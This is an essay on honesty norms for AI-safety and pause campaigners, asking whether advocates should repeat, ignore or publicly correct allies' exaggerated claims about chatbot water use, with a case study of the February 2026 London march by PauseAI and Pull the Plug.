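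Another reason for a rule is that one person's act can damage trust that many others rely on. *naive consequentialism as a thought terminating cliche* gives the standard example of a doctor who could kill one patient and save two others with her organs. This would save one more life than it took, but it would damage everyone's trust in medicine. "Naive consequentialism" is a calculation that counts only the three patients. A councillor who discovers that a pause group knowingly printed the bottle claim will probably be more suspicious of the next leaflet about extinction, even if it comes from a group that never mentioned water. The group that lied gets all of the votes it won but bears only part of the lost trust, so each group has a reason to lie more than is good for the movement. The argument assumes that audiences notice the lie and blame other groups for it too.

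The remaining reason is that people are more useful to one another when others can predict them. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people want, makes this argument in *Integrity for consequentialists* (2016). He picks the action whose consequences he likes best, but when he imagines those consequences, he pretends that picking the action causes everyone to know he is the kind of person who picks it. If he considers revealing a friend's secret, for example, he imagines that the friend knew all along that he would, and so would probably never have told him.

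Christiano makes decisions as if people's past opinions of him depended on what he does tomorrow. This isn't literally true, but he thinks it gives nearly the right answer, because people judge him by his record, his reputation, the behaviour of people like him, and their own reading of his character, which all track what he would actually do.

He also explains why a small chance of being caught doesn't make bad behaviour much safer. Suppose Alice will notice Bob's bad behaviour either half the time or one time in twenty. To deter him equally, she needs a penalty ten times as large in the second case. She also has about a tenth as much experience of how people behave when they are that hard to catch, so each instance changes her opinion nearly ten times as much. Bob's expected loss is therefore roughly the same in both cases. A journalist may be unlikely to check a leaflet about water, but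 one who does, and who finds that the campaign knew its claim was false, can report that the people who run it are dishonest.

Christiano will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself give away a secret. He thinks the principle "my word is inviolable" is too strict, since the people who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks it doesn't go far enough, because a person who honors only the literal content of his word is "only a marginally more useful ally than someone with no scruples at all".

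People who are honest only for the sake of the results can be harder to trust. One example in *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* (2022) is that people trust someone who abhors lying more than someone who merely doesn't want a liar's reputation. Someone who acts with integrity only because it brings good results might one day find an argument that it no longer does. Pause advocates are particularly open to this suspicion because they believe the stakes are about as high as they can be. Six years after the essay, Christiano himself wrote that his attempts to squeeze other moral intuitions into a consequentialist justification had involved some motivated reasoning. He had less conviction about the whole subject but still found behaving with integrity an unusually robust conclusion.

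### What counts as a lie

In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), Yudkowsky defined the rule against lying as not saying what you believe to be literally false in a context where people will probably go on thinking that you believe it. The rule allows jokes, quotations and keeping the truth to yourself. He took the idea from the wizards of Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who may withhold the truth but never speak falsely. He thought that the rule makes people easier to believe, and that checking each sentence trains them to notice their own half-truths.

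He then explained why he couldn't quite promise to follow it. He would lie to the Gestapo about people hidden in his attic. Replying "I can neither confirm nor deny" would give them away unless he also said it on ordinary days when he had nothing to hide, and nobody can live like that. So he proposed a looser code, under which a person should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and be completely frank when anyone asks in what circumstances she would lie. He insisted that admitting to a policy of lying doesn't excuse the lies, and that every exception has to be one she would defend in public.

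He worried that even writing this down was dangerous, because people tend to disregard any rule that has stated exceptions. "Don't kill" works partly because people recite it as absolute and don't dwell on the exception for soldiers. This is a further argument for near-absolute rules, and it applies with some force to a campaign of volunteers. "We don't repeat false claims" is easy to remember, but adding "unless the expected benefit is very large" would encourage every volunteer to calculate whether a particular claim qualifies.

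*Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, a 2019 reply, criticizes the literal rule because ordinary language is ambiguous and what counts as "literally" false depends on context. A skilled speaker can deceive people without breaking the rule, for example by saying "Campaigners say that each prompt uses a bottle of water," which is literally true even if the campaigners are wrong.

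Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, attacked this kind of skill in *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023), written with Gabe Alfour. They had talked to many people in AI safety who thought that stopping the race to build human-level AI would be best but was infeasible, and that asking for it would make them look extreme. These people would instead ask for something feasible and be tactical about the rest, without ever stating an outright falsehood. Leahy and Alfour call this lying. They hold that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is a lie whatever the intention, and that doing it to gain influence is lying for personal gain.

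They mainly criticized supporters of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set out the safeguards they will need before they build more capable models. They said people who privately wanted to stop had praised these policies so loudly that politicians saw those who openly wanted to stop as a fringe. They called Christiano "the loudest silence". He answered that he had never hidden his views on the dangers of AI. He often pointed out that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, and usually added that this looked costly and politically hard.

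Other readers objected to the definition. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Gabe also posted the piece, the most popular reply was that hiding one's beliefs may be misleading, and arguably dishonest, but isn't what people mean by a lie. The same commenter denied that campaigning for one's second choice is dishonest. A person who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 as more achievable, so long as he doesn't disguise what he wants. This seems right, but most of the accusation still holds, since Leahy and Gabe were complaining about people who did disguise what they wanted.

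A more damaging objection was that some people didn't hold the belief they were accused of hiding. One commenter thought that well-designed scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator enforced them. Leahy and Gabe may have made the same mistake as the man who counted people who half agreed with him as members of his coalition. A colleague of Christiano's added that accusing people of bad faith without very strong evidence ends the conversation, because nobody can take anybody's words at face value.

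The comments also discussed a case in which accurate quotations might have misled people. Control AI, a campaign group, had a truck circling Parliament Square in London. The group's website soon listed a director who also worked at Conjecture. The truck played a video of Christiano giving a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover, and a message on its back attacked responsible scaling. One commenter thought the quotations were accurate but worried that viewers would assume the people in the video agreed with the campaign. A joint rally can create the same impression even if nobody is misquoted.

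PauseAI sides with Leahy and Gabe in its written rules, though less angrily. Its rule against tactical self-censorship applies to its own members, and PauseAI's reason for it is that if every organisation hid its fears, "no-one is left to speak the truth". That reason is compatible with some organisations hiding theirs, so PauseAI could work beside a group that keeps quiet about extinction to stay welcome in ministers' offices. Leahy and Gabe regard such a group as lying and as an obstacle.

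The rule against rumours is harder to apply than it looks. The bottle claim appeared in the Washington Post, so a conscientious volunteer might reasonably think it had been verified. PauseAI is in some ways stricter about claims concerning AI itself. It tells members not to say that AI *will* take over, or that human-level AI will arrive in a given number of years, because nobody can know.

### Whose words the norms cover

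The table shows the gap in these norms by marking whether each norm allows each of the eight things an advocate might do with the bottle claim.

| What she does | No literal falsehoods | Act as if everyone knew | Don't mislead by hiding beliefs | No rumours, no self-censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the claim in her leaflet | No | No | No | No |
| Reposts it, or writes "campaigners say" | Yes | No | No | No |
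| Argues from the ally's premise | Yes | If her doubt is plain | If her doubt is plain | Unclear |
| Picks the true arguments that suit the audience | Yes | If she would happily explain the choice | Unless it hides her fear of extinction | Unless it hides her fear of extinction |
| Gives the ally a platform | Yes | Depends what the audience infers | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stays silent beside him | Yes | Depends what the audience infers | Unclear | Unclear |
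| Marches with him under her own placard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrects him | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These norms are firm about what an advocate says herself but vague about how she should respond to what others say. All of them allow her to correct an ally, but none clearly requires it, probably because they were written to help a person make her own word reliable. Yudkowsky's soldiers essay does concern other people's arguments, but only how to judge them.

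The fourth row describes a mistake that PauseAI's members could easily make. An advocate who starts with water use and never mentions extinction breaks the rule against self-censorship, even if all her figures are correct.

Silence is the hardest case to classify. Read literally, Leahy and Gabe's principle seems to condemn it, because the advocate hides her belief that the bottle claim is false and the audience predictably goes on believing it. But the audience got the claim from the ally and would have believed it even if she had not been there. Her silence misleads people only so far as it suggests that she agrees, which depends on the setting. Leahy and Gabe's remedy is also narrower than their principle. They ask people to state their true beliefs about "grave matters", meaning whether AI development should stop, and the water used to cool a chatbot's servers is hardly such a matter.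 An advocate who tells every audience that she fears extinction has done what they ask, even if she stays silent about the bottle claim.

People who keep quiet may also judge themselves too kindly. Yudkowsky quotes the summary of seven experiments, with 3,883 participants, that compared leaving information out with telling a lie meant to help the listener. Speakers often thought the omission was more ethical, while listeners often thought the lie was. He admitted that this made him doubt whether his own code did anyone else much good. The experiments concerned lies meant to help the listener, so they don't justify the leaflet. But they do suggest that a councillor who learns that the advocate knew the figure was wrong and kept quiet may resent it more than the advocate expects.

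Yudkowsky's point about refusing to confirm or deny also applies to panels. People can infer something about a speaker's views from her silence unless she is consistently silent. Kaufman usually objects to arguments he thinks are weak, so when he lets one pass, people who know him will reasonably conclude that he accepts it. An advocate who never comments on other speakers' claims, and says so at the start, can sit through the bottle speech without misleading anyone about her own views. Christiano's test gives the same result, because if everyone knew that she never corrects fellow speakers, nobody would take her silence for agreement. But she could no longer vouch for an ally by appearing next to him.

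The audience might still leave just as wrong about water. These norms forbid an advocate to give people a false belief, but they barely cover false beliefs that people got from someone else. Masley thinks the same commitment to honesty obliges the advocate to correct those in public, which requires the further premise that she owes listeners the truth about her allies' claims as well as her own.

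## The case for correcting allies in public

Andy Masley has been acting on that premise since January 2025. He had studied physics and philosophy, had cared about climate change since he was a teenager, and wrote a blog with about 50 readers, most of them friends. In Bateman and Masley's *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, he recalled strangers at parties telling him that ChatGPT was terrible for the environment. When he questioned this, they asked why he was defending it and took him for a "tech bro". He wrote a post to show such people, and it spread within a day or two. He told WIRED that he was "just some guy" interested in how the media handled the subject. By then, writers with large followings, such as Matthew Yglesias and Noah Smith, were linking to his work on water.

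People began asking Masley why, if he feared advanced AI, he didn't go along with the crowds who were angry about data centres. He answered in a 2026 essay on how the data-centre backlash relates to AI safety, and called his opinions "not-super-confident". Before he found the error in *Empire of AI*, he had decided to stop writing about data centres for a while, partly because he couldn't tell whether his work was doing good or serious harm.

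He proposes a fairly modest duty. He wants nobody in AI safety to use statistics they know to be false, and at least one person in the field to say publicly that the movement won't use them. He doesn't say that every advocate must correct every ally.

### Masley's reasons

Masley says his core reason is that AI safety people ask others to believe something very strange. The idea that machines may outmatch humanity within a lifetime sounds like science fiction, or like a trick by the technology companies. He thinks people are also right to be wary, because those who hold extreme beliefs often use them as an excuse to break ordinary rules. A campaigner who lies about AI's water use because she thinks extinction matters more is doing what a wary listener would expect. The listener may conclude that she adopted the belief because it lets her break the rules, or that she has stopped listening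 to anyone who disagrees.

A listener can't check a campaigner's claims about whether a superhuman system would obey anyone, so he may judge her reliability by a claim he can check, such as how much water a prompt uses. Suppose he starts out thinking she is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that careful campaigners get a simple figure wrong one time in ten and careless ones five times in ten. If her water figure is wrong, the chance that she is careful falls from one half to one in six, and he trusts what she says about extinction less too.

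This argument applies only to listeners who check claims, and it concerns what a campaigner says herself. If a false figure came from an ally, the argument gives her a reason to keep it out of her own leaflet. It gives her a reason to correct him only if listeners see the two of them as one campaign.

Masley also worries about how a society argues over a danger it doesn't yet understand. He imagines someone in the 1930s who hears that physicists have discovered the neutron and infers that nuclear weapons could appear within a few decades. She could try to make everyone accept her account of the danger by using emotional and rhetorical tricks on people her arguments wouldn't persuade. But others who believe different accounts just as sincerely will use the same tricks. The public splits into camps that don't talk to each other, and newcomers join one more or less by chance. When the weapons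 arrive, people are too attached to their camps to adjust. He counts the claim that data centres are destroying local water supplies as one of these tricks, and calls using it "burning the commons".

The history only partly fits the illustration. The United States built the first nuclear weapons in secret, and wide public debate began only after it had used them. Masley praises the debate across universities and government, because managing nuclear weapons took complicated, counterintuitive moves that nobody could have reduced to a slogan. A pause advocate may reply that superhuman AI won't allow time for such a debate after it is built. If she thinks the dangerous systems are three years away, a healthier public debate in ten years would come too late. Masley's argument is strongest for people as unsure as he is. He says he probably has "an unbelievable number of blind spots" of his own.

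He thinks bad arguments also affect who joins. AI safety requires judgement under extreme uncertainty, and he argues that a movement that recruits with lazy statistics will attract people who think lazily, especially if they refuse to question the statistics later. He offers no evidence for this, and the harm would depend on what the recruits do. A research group would suffer from members who can't weigh evidence, but someone who carries a placard for an afternoon doesn't need that skill. It matters more if the same person is running a local chapter and talking to journalists a year later. Believing the bottle claim isn't a sign of lazy thinking, but refusing to look at the correction might be.

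Another of his reasons applies specifically to claims about water and energy. In early 2025 he kept meeting people who had never tried a chatbot, almost always because they had heard that chatbots were bad for the environment, so they couldn't see how quickly the models were improving. He regards that improvement as the easiest argument for taking the risks seriously. He thinks it is hard to believe both that a prompt is incredibly wasteful and that it does something shockingly powerful. People who call AI wasteful tend to end up calling it useless, and their friends reward them for refusing to reconsider.

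People can believe that AI is both wasteful and powerful, as a moon rocket is. It is also unclear whether the belief that AI is wasteful leads to contempt for AI or follows from it. In the interview with Bateman, Masley described people who first decide that AI is bad and then count everything it emits as waste. He compared them to Catholic environmentalists who discover that Protestant churches use a great deal of energy and must close. If the contempt comes first, a corrected water figure probably won't remove it. But a researcher could test this argument fairly easily by correcting the bottle claim for half the people in a survey and then asking everyone how capable they think AI is. If the corrected half rated AI as more capable, pause advocates would have a reason to correct the claim even if they cared nothing for honesty.

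Masley's last reason is partly about pride. The most painful thing he heard in 2025 was a panellist asking whether effective altruists were "just hopping on the AI bandwagon". He had worried about AI since 2016 and put up with a lot of scorn for it. He fears that serious people will dismiss the risk of extinction, like the claim about the bottle, as a rumour spread by people who already disliked AI, and he thinks that pushing back on the rumours will help them tell the difference. Of all his reasons, this one most directly supports speaking up, because nobody notices when an advocate merely declines to repeat a false claim.

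Standing apart from the backlash also has a drawback, because some people already confuse AI safety with the AI companies. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* argues that ordinary people distrust AI safety because those two executives keep raising it, and that safety people end up sounding like "one of them". Someone who already suspects this will probably feel vindicated on hearing an AI safety advocate explain that data centres use little water.

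Some opponents draw the distinction Masley wants. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has long dismissed fears of extinction, wrote in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* that he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely hold those fears. He was angry at organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. But he also said he deeply disagrees with the people he respects, so their honesty has not won his support for a pause.

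### What he does not claim

Masley knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false statistics, and most of the groups he knows will patiently explain, if asked, that the water claims are a little off. Nobody senior in AI safety or effective altruism has asked him to stop. He says he is describing how effective altruists already behave, not asking them to change.

He also thinks it would be ridiculous to shun people who believed the numbers, since everyone has fallen for something. He accepts that worries about jobs and economic power are real. In the interview he called the air pollution from Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis unacceptable and treated the noise from gas turbines at a site in Ashburn, Virginia, as a serious harm that local government had failed to prevent.

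His claim about AI safety groups seems right if it means deliberate lying, but less secure if it includes repeating allies' claims. For Humanity, a podcast about AI risk hosted by John Sherman, devoted an episode in 2026 to David Senter, a Texas farmer who is president of the American Agriculture Movement. Senter described wells drying up where data centres had moved in, and livestock staying as far as they could from a new site. The published episode notes are more careful than most campaign material. Their writer labels the livestock story as one man's observation and adds that there is no veterinary evidence for viral claims about cattle stillbirths. The notes also cite a University of Texas study that found data centres could take 3 to 9% of the state's water by 2040, a serious concern in a dry region.

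But the writer repeats Senter's account of the wells without saying whether anyone has checked it. Using the notes to correct part of what an ally said is gentler than contradicting him on air, but it reaches fewer people, since those who only listen to the episode may never see the notes.

### If the false claim were winning

In November 2026 residents of ten American states voted directly on questions about data centres. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #85* reported that voters backed new restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts. The campaigns had focused on environmental damage, noise and electricity bills. Nobody knows how many votes were won by false figures about water, but suppose that those figures made a difference.

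Masley's essay doesn't quite address this case. He suspects that the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for AI safety even when it wins, partly because he thinks local restrictions barely slow AI, so honesty and strategy lead him to the same conclusion. He makes one exception, for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls, which he thinks might be good policy. A pause advocate who wants that moratorium, and thinks the bottle claim is helping to bring it about, has to work out which of his reasons still apply to her.

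His reasons about wary listeners, lazy recruits and confusion with the backlash are all predictions about what will happen to the movement, so a run of victories would be some evidence against them, though not conclusive. Voters who turn down a data centre haven't yet had to decide whether to believe anyone about extinction, so the harm may come later. Almost no victory would count against the prediction that people who think AI is wasteful will come to think it useless, because they could vote down every data centre in the country while still thinking that AI was a toy.

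The argument about the 1930s contains a moral claim as well as a prediction. Masley objects that tricks lead people into positions they "might not otherwise have assented to". This objection is stronger if the trick works, because more people have been fooled. Since the objection is to tricking people, it applies to silence about an ally's honest mistake only when people would take the silence as agreement.

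In *AI #138 Part 2*, one of his newsletters about AI, Zvi Mowshowitz considers whether a pause movement should recruit people who oppose AI for bad reasons. A well-known poster called Roon had joked that he could run such a movement much better than the rationalists by recruiting "everyone on Instagram who thinks chatgpt is evaporating the rainforest", and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had conceded that she was too caught up in her old world. Mowshowitz agrees that an alliance built on invalid arguments would have more impact if the only goal were to be as anti-AI as possible, but denies that it would be better. He expects that the people it empowered would do a lot of damage, while those who had recruited them would have a lesser role.

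He also argues from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. He thinks AI safety people have had influence only because others could see that they weren't the type to do this. Others would never have trusted them if they had kept to a principle only while it was useful. Christiano gives a similar reason for acting as if everyone already knew what he would do. This explanation of their influence is hard to check, but it is more plausible for officials and researchers, who have dealt with AI safety people for years, than for Roon's recruits on Instagram, who have mostly never heard of them.

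Neither Masley nor Zvi gives up much by being honest about water. Masley thinks local people would usually allow data centres if they knew all the costs and benefits, and Zvi wrote in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* (2026) that he wants more of them built in America. An advocate of a moratorium who corrects the bottle claim gives up an argument that helps her cause. Kaufman is closer to her position, since he would like AI to go slower, but he still objects to the water argument. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* faults the AI industry over copyright, labour practices and overblown promises, and still calls the fixation on water disproportionate.

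### Objections

One objection is that public correction helps the industry. Squirrell (2025), who works for the British campaign group Foxglove, attacked a report that technology lobbyists produced with the Environment Agency for suggesting that people could stop worrying about data centres and drinking water. He pointed out that the government, regulators and the water industry had all warned of a growing strain. He wasn't writing about Masley, but a lobbyist would welcome Masley's figures, and a planning committee might not notice that a national average doesn't measure the strain on its own reservoir.

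The corrector is partly responsible for that effect if she can foresee it, but she can largely avoid it by saying at the same time that the bottle figure is far too high and that a large site can still strain a small town's water supply.

Some people suspect that Masley's funding explains his views. Faster, Please!'s *A deep-dive on data centers* introduces him as an independent writer supported by Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic fund formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook. A reader of his essay joked about refusing to listen to the "mouthpiece for your billionaire overlords". The funding is a good reason to check his calculations, as Hao did before conceding her error. Masley told Bateman that he relies partly on EcoLogits, an organisation that estimates AI's energy and water use and is much more critical of AI than he is.

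He is less reliable when a correction mixes fact with his own judgement. The podcast Chain of Thought, where he appeared as director of Effective Altruism DC, advertised Hao's mistake as a 4,500-fold error. Her misprinted unit accounts for only a factor of 1,000. The rest seems to come from Masley's estimate of what the site would use, which she rejects. An advocate who repeats the larger number presents a disputed estimate as part of an admitted mistake, and gives an angry ally an easy way to dismiss the whole correction.

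Allies may also take correction as betrayal. Masley says that AI safety people should talk to opponents of data centres as "intelligent friends we respected" who had got one question wrong. He doesn't always do this himself. He calls the statistics "goofy", the backlash "basically a minor mass moral panic" and its politics "disturbingly illiberal". A farmer who has spent months fighting a project near his land is unlikely to feel respected by that.

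His record is also weak evidence of how allies would react, because he mostly corrects newspapers and a bestselling author, none of whom campaign with him. Hao thanked him, but journalists are supposed to welcome corrections, and a volunteer who is corrected in front of his neighbours may stop coming.

Arguing about water also takes time and attention. Zvi thinks the concern about water is "a classic moral panic" but only a symptom, and that people oppose data centres because they distrust AI, technology companies, big money and new building in general. He thinks arguments about costs and benefits win over only a few percent of people. He quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who tried telling people about closed-loop cooling, tax payments and new jobs, and kept hearing "I don't believe them". He still recommends answering false concerns directly, but doubts that it will matter much. If he is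 right, an advocate who spends an evening on evaporation rates has probably wasted time that could have gone to talking about extinction.

Masley's modest version of the duty largely meets this objection. If one person does the research and publishes it, the others only need to link to it, not become experts on cooling. An advocate on a panel still has to respond when the moderator turns to her, but she can say in one sentence that she thinks the figure is much too high and that she came to talk about something else.

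A sympathetic reader, commenting under the essay, objects that honesty goes unrewarded. The reader points out that people invent strange stories about effective altruists however careful they are, and finds it hard to argue from consequences that public debate rewards them for refusing to mislead people. The reader wonders whether this makes the commitment "deontological", meaning a rule that one keeps whatever the results. If the reader were right about everybody, Masley's predictions about trust would fail, but his objection to tricking people would still stand.

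But the same reader reports becoming much more favourable to effective altruism because its members have so often been correct and honest, and connects this with a strategy of influencing elites. One admirer in a comment section is weak evidence, and people who read long essays about data centres aren't typical voters. Still, if the reward comes mainly from a small, attentive audience, its value depends on how a pause would come about. It would matter a lot if ministers and their advisers had to be convinced that superhuman AI is dangerous, and much less if ballot measures on data centres could win one.

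## The case for marching together while each group speaks for itself

An advocate who refuses to print the bottle claim, but doesn't want to spend her time correcting it, can still march beside someone who believes it. On this view, allies need to share a goal but not their reasons for it, and each is responsible only for its own words. None of the honesty norms forbids this, provided she carries her own placard. Most defenders of this arrangement are protest organisers, and they tried it on a fairly large scale in London in February 2026.

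### Wanting the same thing for different reasons

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed a theory of such alliances in the 1990s, though he was thinking about judges. Judges who disagree about the philosophy of law still have to decide cases together. They can often agree that one side should win, for a reason narrow enough that none of them has to give up anything fundamental. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. One of his examples is the protection of endangered species. One person thinks that people have duties to other species, another worries about unstable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant contains a medicine. All three can support the same law without lying. Sunstein also thought such agreements show the losing side a kind of respect, because the court doesn't condemn their deepest beliefs.

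Sunstein contrasted this with agreement on a general principle among people who disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone favours racial equality, for example, but people disagree about particular policies proposed in its name. Such agreement is easy to reach but settles much less. A movement that campaigns for a "pause" could have either kind of agreement, depending on whether its members mean the same thing by the word.

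Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Researchers worried about present harms and those worried about more advanced systems often seemed to be in separate camps. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that would serve both, while keeping their different outlooks. They were writing for scholars, who can usually write down what they have agreed.

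The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence shows how well this can work on paper. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon all signed, though they presumably disagree about what is wrong with AI.

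All of them could sign truthfully because the text commits them to so little. A short preamble mentions fears about people becoming economically obsolete, losing their freedom or dignity, and going extinct, but only as concerns that others have raised. It describes superintelligence as the companies' stated goal and doesn't predict that they will reach it. Even someone who thinks AI is hype could sign honestly, though he might see no need for the ban. The text doesn't mention water use. The ban would end only once scientists were convinced the technology was safe and the public accepted it. This also protects the signatories from each other, since neither scientists' confidence nor public enthusiasm for cheap chatbots would be enough on its own to end the ban.

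The drawback is that the statement is vague about everything else. The signatories did not say who would enforce the ban or how anyone would measure public support, and they might disagree as soon as somebody drafted a law. But nobody reading the list of names would think that Prince Harry had endorsed Steve Bannon's other opinions.

### The march of 28 February

The organisers of a march have a harder job, because the marchers have no agreed text. PauseAI UK planned the London march with Pull the Plug, a campaign about AI's present harms. According to Transformer, a former film-industry story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion had set up Pull the Plug only a few months earlier. Several smaller groups joined, including Assemble, which campaigns for citizens' assemblies. The route ran from OpenAI's London office past those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google.

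Before the march, Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told effective altruists that most people in AI safety liked the idea of a big-tent coalition but had misgivings once they met actual partners who didn't stress existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with, but had still kept the two brands clearly distinct, with a separate sign-up page for PauseAI and separate demands about slowing the most advanced AI development. In reply, one reader warned of a conflationary alliance, in which members use the same words for different things. Another objected that talk of present harms distracts people from the main problem.

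PauseAI and Pull The Plug kept their messages separate when signing people up. On its sign-up page, PauseAI warned of extinction and demanded that the head of every AI company publicly support a "pause in principle", a promise to stop if every other developer stops at the same time and independent auditors check. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said that he would support one, so among the top three companies only the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had yet to do so. On its *March Against The Machines* form, Pull The Plug called on the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and decide how Britain uses AI. The form did not mention PauseAI, a pause or extinction.

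PauseAI seems to have sharpened its difference from Pull the Plug over time. When 24 people had registered, its page had the same title as Pull the Plug's, "March Against the Machines". By the time 92 had registered, PauseAI was advertising an "AI Safety March" and promising speeches by "people who deeply understand the technology" instead of talks by scientists.

These safeguards meant that nobody who came through PauseAI had joined under false pretences. But they also left the alliance without the agreement on what to do that Sunstein's theory requires. The two groups agreed only on a date and a route. One wanted company bosses to back an international halt. The other wanted the public to have a binding say, and a citizens' assembly could vote for faster AI.

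Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that they did not agree on everything and had come with different concerns, such as safety, labour and art, but that they had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Acknowledging the differences was a good disclaimer, but the claim of a shared conclusion was somewhat overstated, since nobody had asked Pull the Plug's recruits to support slowing down, and at least one marcher thought that calls for regulation were futile.

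The speakers had different concerns. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, talked about autonomous weapons and compared the present with the dawn of nuclear weapons, when states had shown that they could cooperate. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time. In a mocking report for the Spectator, apparently about this march, Lloyd Evans wrote that he had to repeat the slogan "not too late to regulate", and complained that the leader of the anti-robot movement had turned everyone into robots. But anyone there who wanted regulation, for whatever reason, could have shouted it honestly.

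Other claims made that day were harder to share. One speaker objected that nuclear reactors would power new data centres, which is the kind of argument Kaufman didn't want to strengthen. A marcher also heard someone claim that Anthropic had given in to the Pentagon, which had been pressing the company for wider military use of its models. Rote Fahne News' *London*, a German left-wing report on the march, correctly states that Anthropic held firm and OpenAI took the contract.

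The rule that each group answers only for its own words is less convincing for the speeches than for the placards. People in the crowd have no control over what is said into the microphone, but PauseAI UK, as a co-organiser, was partly responsible for it, even when an ally had picked the speaker. Fournes's disclaimer helped with the people who heard it. With almost no effort, the host could have said at each stop that the speakers spoke only for themselves.

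### How many came, and for whom

Around 300 people attended the march at its peak. Pull the Plug put the total for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, at 500, which is compatible because people came and went. Salleh (2026), in *for concern of biocultural regionalists*, circulated a text from Extinction Rebellion's British branch that gave nearly 300. But in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer who had been there wrote of marching with "thousands of other people", far more than anyone else counted. This is a small example of the main problem, because an ally overstated the march's size in PauseAI's favour, and PauseAI knows roughly how big the march was.

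People also disagree about how many marchers each group brought. Miller later wrote that the two groups had turned out in equal numbers, which would make about 150 each. Another participant guessed three to one for Pull the Plug, partly from the sign-up figures, which would leave PauseAI with about 75. PauseAI's page eventually had 227 registrations. At its protest the previous summer, slightly more than 100 people had registered and about 75 had come. At the same rate, 227 registrations would produce at most 170 marchers, so Miller's figure looks more likely. The three-to-one estimate would mean that only a third of those registered turned up. Neither estimate is exact because, as Miller pointed out, many people came for both groups.

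A coalition can bring in more people without persuading anyone. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organiser noticed that virtually everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going, and that leaflets and posters had done very little. If protests grow through friends of friends, a second organisation is useful for its members' contacts. Pull the Plug did reach new people. Transformer's reporter had expected the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon to come up in every conversation, but the marchers she asked hadn't been following it.

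The split matters because of what the groups said about the crowd afterwards. PauseAI (2026) spoke for all the marchers in the opening sentence of its press release, announcing that more than 300 people had marched "to demand that the CEOs of leading AI companies publicly support a pause". Between half and three-quarters of them may have come through a group that had made no such demand. Further down, the release follows the rule that each group speaks for itself. It lists the separate aims of PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and Assemble, and quotes a Pull the Plug spokesperson on how politicians are giving AI the power to change people's lives.

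Extinction Rebellion's volunteer also interpreted the march in her own group's terms. She reported that "we were asking for a pause", meaning one long enough for people to decide together what to build. She thought the march's message closely matched her group's three demands, which include citizens' assemblies. So PauseAI and Extinction Rebellion each told their supporters that the crowd had asked for a pause, but they meant different things by it. Sunstein would count this as the weaker kind of agreement, in which people accept a principle but still dispute its content.

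### What marchers made of one another

One marcher, who wrote about the day on LessWrong, expects everyone to die if the laboratories build superintelligence, but is otherwise optimistic about AI. He enjoyed his first protest, where he walked in a crowd that included people who didn't want humanity to kill itself, and he liked Fournes's speech. But he thought most of the other marchers were foolish, and that the few mentions of extinction got lost in a generic left-wing complaint about big technology companies. He was afraid that by marching he had lent weight to that complaint, which he hadn't wanted to do.

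He accepts that groups with deep disagreements should be able to ally where their interests overlap. He complained that Pull the Plug hadn't seemed to be cooperating with him. He didn't blame PauseAI, and he might go to another of its protests, though probably not one it organised with a group he disliked.

PauseAI's volunteers thought they gave up little by marching with other groups. One who works for the group full time replied that the march was aimed at the public, journalists and politicians, not at readers of LessWrong. He said that turnout had grown and the message had been only slightly diluted. He thought that people who already feared losing power over their lives to AI were close to fearing extinction. A second attendee said that he had expected to feel conflicted but came away with more trust in the organisers' judgement.

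The host had led a chant telling chief executives and "techbros" to get back in the basement, and PauseAI UK's members spent days arguing in their group chat about the word "techbros". One member thought the word's opponents had won. During the march another supporter started his own chant, "Anyone builds it we all die, it is time to pause AI", which caught on a little near the front, though the LessWrong writer never heard it.

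Another marcher had the opposite complaint. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, the writer objects to "a lot of AI hype from speakers and organisers", meaning talk of extinction and praise of AI as transformative alongside calls to limit it. The writer considers such talk often nonsensical and remote from how most people encounter AI, and calls it the worst possible basis for a popular front. The writer also wasn't pleased to see PauseAI presented as an equal partner.

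Two people at the same march each came away thinking the other side had set the tone. People probably notice the speeches they dislike. Two blog posts aren't enough to tell who was closer to the truth, but Transformer's account suggests a mixture, with PauseAI's leaders speaking about existential risk and other speakers about other topics.

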